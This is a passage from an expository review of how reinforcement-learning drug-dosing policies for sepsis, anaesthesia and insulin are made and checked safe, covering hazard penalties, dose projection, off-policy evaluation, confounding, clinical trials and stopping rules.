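A less ambitious approach is to list specific decisions that doctors agree are dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician, the sepsis policy from 2018. They defined four hazards and counted how often doctors in MIMIC-III made each decision when the situation arose:

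| Situation | Dangerous decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 54% |
| Arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | maximum vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Low arterial pressure and low pressure in the central veins | no fluid | 54% |
| Normal or high arterial pressure, high pressure in the central veins and over 10 litres of excess fluid | maximum fluid dose | 37% |

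Two of the hazards are failures to treat, so a policy can't look safe by withholding all treatment. A network that learns costs from doctors' choices might copy the decisions in the first row, though some of them may have been right. Doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure and lower lactate, who may have tolerated it well.

Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30, chosen by trial and error, for each dangerous decision. Doctors had made such decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 recorded points, or 2.2%. The original AI Clinician chose them at 20,079 points. The retrained version chose them at 18,929, or 1.9%, which is 12% fewer than the doctors.

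The penalty is fixed and applies to single steps, with no limit on the total over a patient's whole stay. The total of 18,929 doesn't show how many patients were affected. The fourth hazard depends on the fluid a patient has accumulated, so a check on one step can use information about the trajectory, but this check has no effect until the patient has 10 litres too much.

OGSRL's urine budget may conflict with avoiding the same hazard. Festor and colleagues found that doctors were more likely to give large amounts of fluid to already overloaded patients when urine output was low. They call this practice common but potentially harmful, and say it may not help the kidneys. A policy that has to keep urine output up could learn to do the same unless it also has a budget for excess fluid.

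### Correcting doses and declining to advise

Software can also correct a dose after the policy has proposed it. In *Deep learning guided propofol ketamine dosing and inflammation trajectories in elderly burns*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 614 episodes of anaesthesia in burn patients aged 65 or over. Their policy, a form of CQL, adjusts the rate of the anaesthetic propofol and adds ketamine, a second anaesthetic.

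A *projection* replaces any forbidden dose with the nearest permitted one. The limit for propofol is 100 µg per kg per minute, so if the current rate is 95 and the policy selects 110, the patient would get 100. The system also limits ketamine and how fast either drug's rate can change. When recent data are sparse or the predictions are too uncertain, the system makes no recommendation and shows the doctor which measurements are missing. It made no recommendation at 7.3% of decisions.

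Yuan and colleagues report a dose-limit violation rate of 0.0% with the projection and 4.2% without it. The projection would produce a rate of 0.0% for any policy, including a random one, so this result isn't evidence that the policy learned to be safe. That guarantee is still useful, and few methods in this field offer one.

The guarantee covers doses but not their effects on the patient. In simulations, arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg for 14.2% of the time with the projection and 13.8% without it, compared with 18.4% for a policy that imitated doctors. A cap on the rate also allows infusion at the maximum rate for the whole operation. For a 70 kg patient, 148 minutes at 100 µg per kg per minute comes to 1,036 mg of propofol, above the average of 807 mg that the policy gave.

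The projection could also enforce a limit on total propofol, but not on time spent at low blood pressure, which depends on blood loss and the surgery as well as the dose.

### Giving more weight to patients who match the policy

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how a new policy would perform from records made under another one. Yan and colleagues did this with a patient model. A different approach looks for recorded patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the new policy would, and gives those patients more weight. The weight of a trajectory is

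> weight = product over all steps of [ π(a given s) / b(a given s) ]

where π is the probability that the new policy gives the recorded treatment a in state s, and b is the probability that doctors give it. *Weighted importance sampling* then averages the recorded outcomes:

> estimated outcome = Σ ( weight × outcome ) / Σ weight

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to evaluate a policy for loop diuretics, which remove excess fluid through the kidneys. The policy decides once a day whether to give the drug. In one group of patients, the policy would always give it, whereas doctors gave it 34% of the time. For these patients, each day with the drug therefore multiplies the trajectory's weight by 1/0.34, or about 2.9, and a day without it reduces the weight to zero. Two days with the drug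 multiply the weight by nearly 9.

Long trajectories make this much harder, because a single mismatch can exclude a patient. Suppose a sepsis policy always gives one particular dose in each state, and doctors agree with it equally often at each of 18 steps, independently. In a test set the size of OGSRL's, about 3,785 stays, the number that match throughout would be:

| Agreement at each step | Stays that match at all 18 steps |
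|---|---|
| 55% | 0.08 |
| 80% | 68 |
| 91% | 693 |
| 95% | 1,503 |

OGSRL's agreement with doctors was 55%. Very few patients in the records can have had a whole course of treatment like the one OGSRL recommends. The number is probably higher than it would be if agreement at each step were independent, since doctors' choices may match the policy throughout for some patients and never for others.

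Lee and colleagues reduced the problem by limiting how much their policy differs from doctors' decisions. They grouped patients into 60 states. In 36 of these, the drug made little difference to the estimated outcome, so the policy leaves the decision to the doctor, and days spent in those states don't change a patient's weight in the estimate. Without this rule, none of their policies matched enough recorded patients for a usable estimate.

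### How many patients the estimate really uses

A few large weights can dominate the average. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*:

> effective sample size = ( Σ weight )² / Σ weight²

Suppose 99 patients each have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 99. The weights add up to 198, their squares add up to 9,900, and the effective sample size is 198²/9,900, or about 4. The estimate is about as reliable as an ordinary average over four patients, because one patient carries half of the total weight.

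For the diuretic policy, Lee and colleagues report an effective sample size of 3,168 from 6,805 hospital stays. Estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%. In the 2,152 stays that included either of two states where the policy disagreed with most doctors, it fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. The effective sample size for these stays was only 550, so the records provide the least evidence about the patients whose treatment the policy would change most.

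*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids multiplying weights. It starts at the last step and trains a model to predict the outcome from the state and treatment. Then, working back to the first step, it trains a model at each step to predict the value of the next state under the new policy. Replacing the reward with the cost gives an estimate of the policy's total cost.

This method can use data from a step even if the doctor later departed from the policy. But its value estimates are unreliable for treatments that doctors seldom gave, and errors at late steps carry over to earlier ones. A *doubly robust* estimate uses importance weights to correct the fitted predictions.

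Methods for evaluating a policy from existing records can disagree badly. Fang and colleagues compared their policy with nine others on the sepsis records. It ranked first under weighted importance sampling and last under the doubly robust estimate. Weighted importance sampling also scored random dosing above CQL, and the doubly robust estimate ranked giving every patient the maximum dose second. A method that produces either result can't support a claim that a policy is safe.

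Yuan and colleagues' burn policy scored highest on all four estimators they used, 24% to 29% above a policy that imitated doctors. (They write that the policy without dose limits scored higher on one estimator, but their table shows the reverse.) They take this agreement as evidence that the burn policy is better. The agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from a flaw in one estimator, but all four used the same records, so none could correct for information missing from those records.

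### When doctors know something the records don't

*Hidden confounding* occurs when something missing from the records affects both the treatment and the outcome. In an invented example, 1,000 patients are frail and 1,000 are robust. The drug has no effect on anyone, and 30% of frail patients and 5% of robust ones die with or without it. Doctors can see who is frail but don't record it. They give the drug to 20% of frail patients and 80% of robust ones.

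| | Frail | Robust | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 200 | 800 | 60 + 40 | 10% |
| Did not receive it | 800 | 200 | 240 + 10 | 25% |

Overall mortality is 17.5%, and it would still be 17.5% if everyone received the drug. Importance sampling estimates that treating everyone would reduce it to 10%, because it uses only the patients who received the drug. Fitted Q evaluation gives the same estimate. The effective sample size of 1,000 is adequate, and a million more records would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

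In the burn study, patients who received ketamine had less inflammation beforehand, and 6.9% of them died in intensive care, compared with 12.1% of those who received propofol alone. Yuan and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences but warn that doctors may have chosen ketamine for patients who seemed more stable. If so, the policy may have learned to add ketamine partly because healthier patients tended to receive it.

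OGSRL has a similar problem because its state leaves out blood pressure, even though hospitals record it and doctors choose vasopressor doses largely by it. If patients with very low pressure get high doses and often die, the effect of low pressure can appear in the patient model as harm from the drug. Adding blood pressure to the state would fix this particular problem.

Lee and colleagues condensed a much broader set of measurements into their 60 states, but say that some confounding may remain. Their policy disagreed most with doctors in two groups of patients with signs of mild kidney impairment, which may be why doctors hesitated to give the drug. The patients who did get the drug could have been those whose kidneys looked most likely to tolerate it.

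### No harm in 50 effective patients

Rare harms are the hardest to estimate from records. If none of n patients has a violation, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is

> upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n. Treating the effective sample size as an ordinary number of patients gives these limits:

| Effective patients, none with a violation | 95% upper limit on the violation rate |
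|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 550 | 0.5% |
| 3,168 | 0.09% |

With an effective sample size of 50 patients, a record with no violations is compatible with harm to almost 6 in 100. If an insulin policy would cause a coma in 1% of patients, there is a 60% chance that none of 50 would have one, so the most likely estimate of its coma rate would be zero.

Even these limits are optimistic, because weights are uneven. If one patient carries a fifth of the total weight, a violation by that patient raises the estimated violation rate by 20 percentage points. If doctors know that a high insulin dose is dangerous for patients with kidney failure and never give it, the records contain no cases of the harm it would do, so an unsafe policy that gives this dose could have an estimated violation rate of zero. OGSRL's guard helps here because it discourages treatment that doctors avoid.

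Collecting more records helps, but slowly. Lee and colleagues obtained 550 effective patients from one year of stays in which their policy disagreed most with doctors. Reaching the roughly 3,000 needed to check a limit of 0.1% would take five and a half years of admissions at the same hospital. Treatment would probably change in that time, and hidden confounding would remain.

### How believable the mortality estimates are

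The diuretic study has the strongest evaluation of the five, and its claim is among the smallest. Lee and colleagues tested the policy on a later year of admissions, reported the effective sample size and found similar improvements with other estimators. Their estimate of mortality under the doctors' own treatment also matched the recorded 6.2%, a basic check that any such study should pass.

Even so, the 95% interval for the overall improvement runs from a 1.05-point reduction in mortality to a 0.03-point increase. Lee and colleagues describe retrospective evaluation as a preliminary step before prospective studies. Their policy has no safety budget. Its reward depends only on survival in hospital, so the result doesn't show whether patients would have more kidney injury or salt imbalances.

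The effect claimed for OGSRL is far larger. A fall in mortality from 6.32% to 1.38% would save about one life for every 20 patients, through better doses of two drugs that doctors already use. Yan and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.48 percentage points across five runs, but this covers only differences between training runs and data splits. It leaves out errors shared by all five patient models, including those caused by the missing blood pressure. The estimate is a reason to test the method further, but quoting it as an expected benefit would be a mistake.

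A better test would use a patient model built from another hospital's records, include blood pressure in the state, and count deaths for at least a month. It could also estimate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the whole improvement. If a modest difference in frailty could explain it, the 78% reduction would be very weak evidence of a benefit.

The AI Clinician's scores are even harder to interpret as survival rates. Festor and colleagues estimate a value of 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for doctors. If they kept the 2018 scale, with 100 for survival and −100 for death, these figures would mean that nearly everyone survives under the original policy and half of all patients die under doctors. Neither outcome is plausible for these patients. The drop from 99.5 to 90 also includes the new penalties, so it doesn't show how many more patients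 would die under the safety rules, if any.

The burn study makes no claim about its policy's effect on mortality, but its estimates of blood pressure and inflammation have the same weakness as OGSRL's. They come from a learned patient model, and the average trajectories cover all 614 episodes in the main cohort, which also supplied the training data. The count of dangerous decisions in the AI Clinician study is more reliable than any of these predicted outcomes because researchers can check it from the recorded state and the policy's recommendation, without predicting how a patient would have responded.

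## Evidence from treated patients

In a trial, patients receive the doses that a policy recommends, so researchers can observe the outcome instead of estimating it from records. However, the known trials of learned drug-dosing policies are small, and in the two with the most detailed results, a doctor could reject any recommended dose.

### Insulin doses that a doctor approves

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained an insulin policy on the records of 12,981 hospital patients. They built a model that predicts a patient's glucose, then trained the policy on that model to earn a high reward while staying close to the doses doctors had given. The method has no cost function separate from the reward and no limit on total cost over a trajectory.

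The reward is highest at a glucose level of about 112 mg/dL and falls to its minimum of −1 at about 219. Any reading below 70 also scores −1, so the policy loses no more for a reading of 40, which can be an emergency, than for one of 69 or 220. (These figures assume that the formula has a misplaced bracket. As printed, it would score every reading at −1.)

In the trial, 16 patients on a diabetes ward received the policy's doses for up to five days. The doctor in charge reviewed the recommendations twice a day, and doctors adopted 90.2% of them. The software could recommend between 1 and 40 units at a time. That cap is loose, because patients in a larger trial at the same hospital and two others typically needed about 30 units a day.

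Between the first and last 24 hours, average glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL. Time in range, the share of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, rose from 61% to 86%. Time below 70 mg/dL hardly changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, which the trial defined as glucose below 40 mg/dL or an episode that required another person's help.

The trial had no control group, and these patients would probably have improved anyway, because they were in hospital to get their glucose under control and ate standard meals. Average glucose fell by 45 mg/dL, exactly the drop that Wang and colleagues had assumed, when planning the trial, that doctors' own adjustments would produce.

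The larger trial did have a control group. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals to doses recommended by software or chosen by senior specialists. They describe the software as machine learning and don't say whether it uses reinforcement learning, although several of them also worked on the 16-patient trial.

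Over five days, time in range averaged 76.4% with the software and 73.6% with the specialists. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 8.0 percentage points, so the software met its target of being no more than 6 points worse. Patients in both groups spent about 3% of the time with glucose between 54 and 70 mg/dL, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia.

Doctors adopted 752 of the software's 760 recommendations. The eight they rejected may have been the most dangerous, and we can't tell from the trial how those doses would have affected patients. Both trials therefore tested the software together with doctors, and neither provides evidence for using the software without a doctor.

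A doctor's approval limits each dose. A good doctor will also remember that a patient had low glucose twice yesterday, but neither trial set a maximum for the whole stay. Doctors may also examine doses less closely as they come to trust the system. Before the 16-patient trial, Wang and colleagues asked endocrinologists to review 40 of the policy's regimens twice, at least two weeks apart. The adoption rate rose by about a third, to 77.5%, and Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to growing trust.

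Neither trial was large enough to detect rare harm. None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycaemia, but the true rate could still be as high as 17%. For the 75 patients in the software group of the randomised trial, the upper limit is about 4%.

### Closed-loop anaesthesia and other trials

In closed-loop control, software measures the patient's response and adjusts the drug itself. *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues, 2014) tested this with the anaesthetic propofol, first in simulation and then in healthy volunteers. Control was more accurate and stable than in published results for other methods, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison with a randomised control group. Healthy volunteers also tolerate errors that could endanger a patient who is bleeding or has sepsis. Moore and colleagues called for more rigorous clinical studies.

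People with type 1 diabetes need more insulin for high-fat meals and less when they exercise after eating, by amounts that differ between people. Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues (2024) ran a proof-of-concept trial of a system that learns these adjustments, reported in *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises*. The review *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* still classes such systems as emerging research tools rather than established care.

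Reinforcement learning has also been used to choose text messages that encourage people with diabetes to take their medication, in the trial reported in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*. A badly chosen message does far less harm than a badly chosen dose, so the trial provides little evidence about safe dosing.

Some studies provide less clinical evidence than their wording suggests. The "human validation" in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* compared recommended insulin doses, which doesn't show what happens to patients who receive them. The model's doses had an average error of 0.9 units, against 1.97 for clinicians.

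The label "AI-assisted" can also mislead, because success with one AI-assisted method isn't evidence for another. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, the label covers many different computational methods. For example, four of the researchers behind the meal and exercise trial also worked on *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of a different kind of algorithm.

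### A pump that stops insulin at 70 mg/dL

The best evidence for an automatic safety limit comes from a simple rule with no learning. Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, studied 247 people with type 1 diabetes who had frequent low glucose at night. All wore an insulin pump and a glucose sensor. In one randomly chosen group, the pump also stopped insulin for up to two hours whenever the sensor reading fell to a set threshold, nearly always 70 mg/dL.

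| Result over three months | With automatic stop | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 121 | 126 |
| Low-glucose events at night, per patient per week | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Average size of a night event (depth and duration combined) | 980 | 1,568 |
| Share of the night below 70 mg/dL | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Share of the night below 50 mg/dL | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Change in glycated haemoglobin (percentage points) | 0.00 | −0.04 |
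| Patients with severe hypoglycaemia | 0 | 4 |

With the automatic stop, the average low-glucose event at night was 37.5% smaller and there were about a third fewer events, which together reduced total exposure to low glucose at night by roughly 57%. Glycated haemoglobin hardly changed in either group, so average glucose did not rise noticeably. No patient developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

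The difference in severe hypoglycaemia is less certain. If the rule had no effect, all four cases would fall in the control group about 7% of the time. The lowest sensor reading during one of the four episodes was 76 mg/dL, so a threshold of 70 would not have stopped the pump then.

Stopping the pump doesn't remove insulin already in the body. After night-time stops that lasted the full two hours, a third of readings were still below 70 mg/dL. Two hours after the pump restarted, 4% were below 70 and 26% were above 200. A rule that predicted low glucose could act earlier, but it would also stop insulin more often when there was no need.

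The pump's manufacturer, Medtronic, sponsored the trial and employed some of its authors, though an independent board reviewed the safety data. Patients knew which group they were in. The sensor that triggered the rule also measured most of the outcomes, so some sensor errors would affect both the rule and the measured outcomes.

The result supports a check that acts at each moment, whatever policy chooses the insulin dose. It doesn't test a limit on the whole trajectory, because the pump has no weekly maximum for low glucose and responds to a reading of 70 mg/dL in the same way whether the patient has had ten hours of low glucose that week or none. Total exposure to low glucose fell because the pump shortened or prevented individual episodes.

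### No trial of a trajectory budget

A search found no study of patients treated with a policy trained under a limit on the whole trajectory. The search covered insulin-dosing studies in PubMed from 2025 onwards, 2026 trials on the general web, and earlier studies already known in the field. It did not cover trial registries, preprints, or recent trials in sepsis, anaesthesia or mechanical ventilation, so such a study may exist.

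To test a budget, researchers could train two versions of the same insulin policy, one with a weekly budget for time below 70 mg/dL and one without, and randomly assign patients to them. Both groups should have the same automatic stop, and doctors should be equally free to reject doses in both. Otherwise, a difference in harm between the groups could be due to those safeguards rather than the budget. The main outcome would be what the budget limits, such as the share of patients who spend more time below 70 mg/dL in a week than the budget allows.

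If 20% of patients exceeded the limit without the budget and 10% with it, such a trial would need about 200 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Showing that the budget also prevents comas would take many more patients.

### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose that 1% of patients have a severe harm under usual care and a new policy halves this to 0.5%. With equal groups, the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the approximate size is

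> patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Here the square bracket is 0.0099 + 0.004975 = 0.014875. Dividing by 0.005² gives 595, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 4,700 patients per group, or 9,400 in all. Even then, the trial would expect only about 47 harmed patients in one group and 23 in the other.

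| Rate under usual care | Rate under the new policy | Per group, 80% chance of detection | Per group, 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 430 | 580 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 900 | 1,200 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Ying and colleagues recruited 149 patients at three hospitals in about 11 months. At that pace, recruiting 9,400 patients would take the same hospitals nearly 60 years, or 60 similar hospitals about three years. Some trials are this large, such as ACCORD, the type 2 diabetes trial described earlier, which had 10,251 patients.

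Aiming to show only that the policy is not much worse than usual care doesn't make the trial smaller. If the true rate is 1% in both groups, ruling out an increase of half a percentage point takes about 6,200 patients per group.

Following high-risk patients for longer helps more. In the control group of the pump trial, severe hypoglycaemia occurred 0.13 times per patient per year, and Bergenstal and colleagues cite the same rate from an earlier trial. If the episodes are independent, about 12% of such patients would have at least one in a year. A trial would need about 350 patients per group to detect a halving of that rate, and its result might not hold for patients less prone to low glucose.

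These figures assume that patients' outcomes are independent. If doctors treat patients in both groups, they may learn from the software and use similar doses for the control group, which would hide a real difference. Randomising whole hospitals avoids this but requires more patients, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. With 100 patients per hospital, even a correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes would double the size of the trial.

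### When to stop for harm

A large trial of an untested policy could injure many people before it ends. An independent safety board therefore compares the groups at planned times and can stop the trial early. The researchers should write the stopping rule in advance, so that hopes for the policy don't influence the decision.

If the board applied the usual 5% test at each of five equally spaced looks, a policy that makes no difference would fail or pass at least one of them by chance about 14% of the time. Most rules therefore require stronger evidence at each look, especially the early ones. Boards often accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit, because waiting for certainty would injure more patients.

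When events are rare, the board can use a simple rule for stopping the trial. If the groups are the same size and the policy has no effect on comas, each coma is equally likely to occur in either group. The board could, for example, stop the trial if all of the first six comas, or at least nine of the first ten, occur under the new policy. A policy with no effect on comas would trigger this rule about 2% of the time.

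But the rule would miss many harmful policies. If the new policy tripled the risk of a coma from 1% to 3%, the rule would stop the trial within the first ten comas only 29% of the time. By the tenth coma, about 500 patients would have joined the trial, and the policy would have caused around five extra comas. The board would need further checks after that, and doctors would still need to be able to take any patient off the policy immediately.

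The policy also has to stay fixed between looks. If it keeps learning during the trial, the first ten comas may have occurred under several versions, so the count no longer measures the safety of the version the next patient will get. Researchers can update the policy between stages, but they should then restart the safety count from zero.
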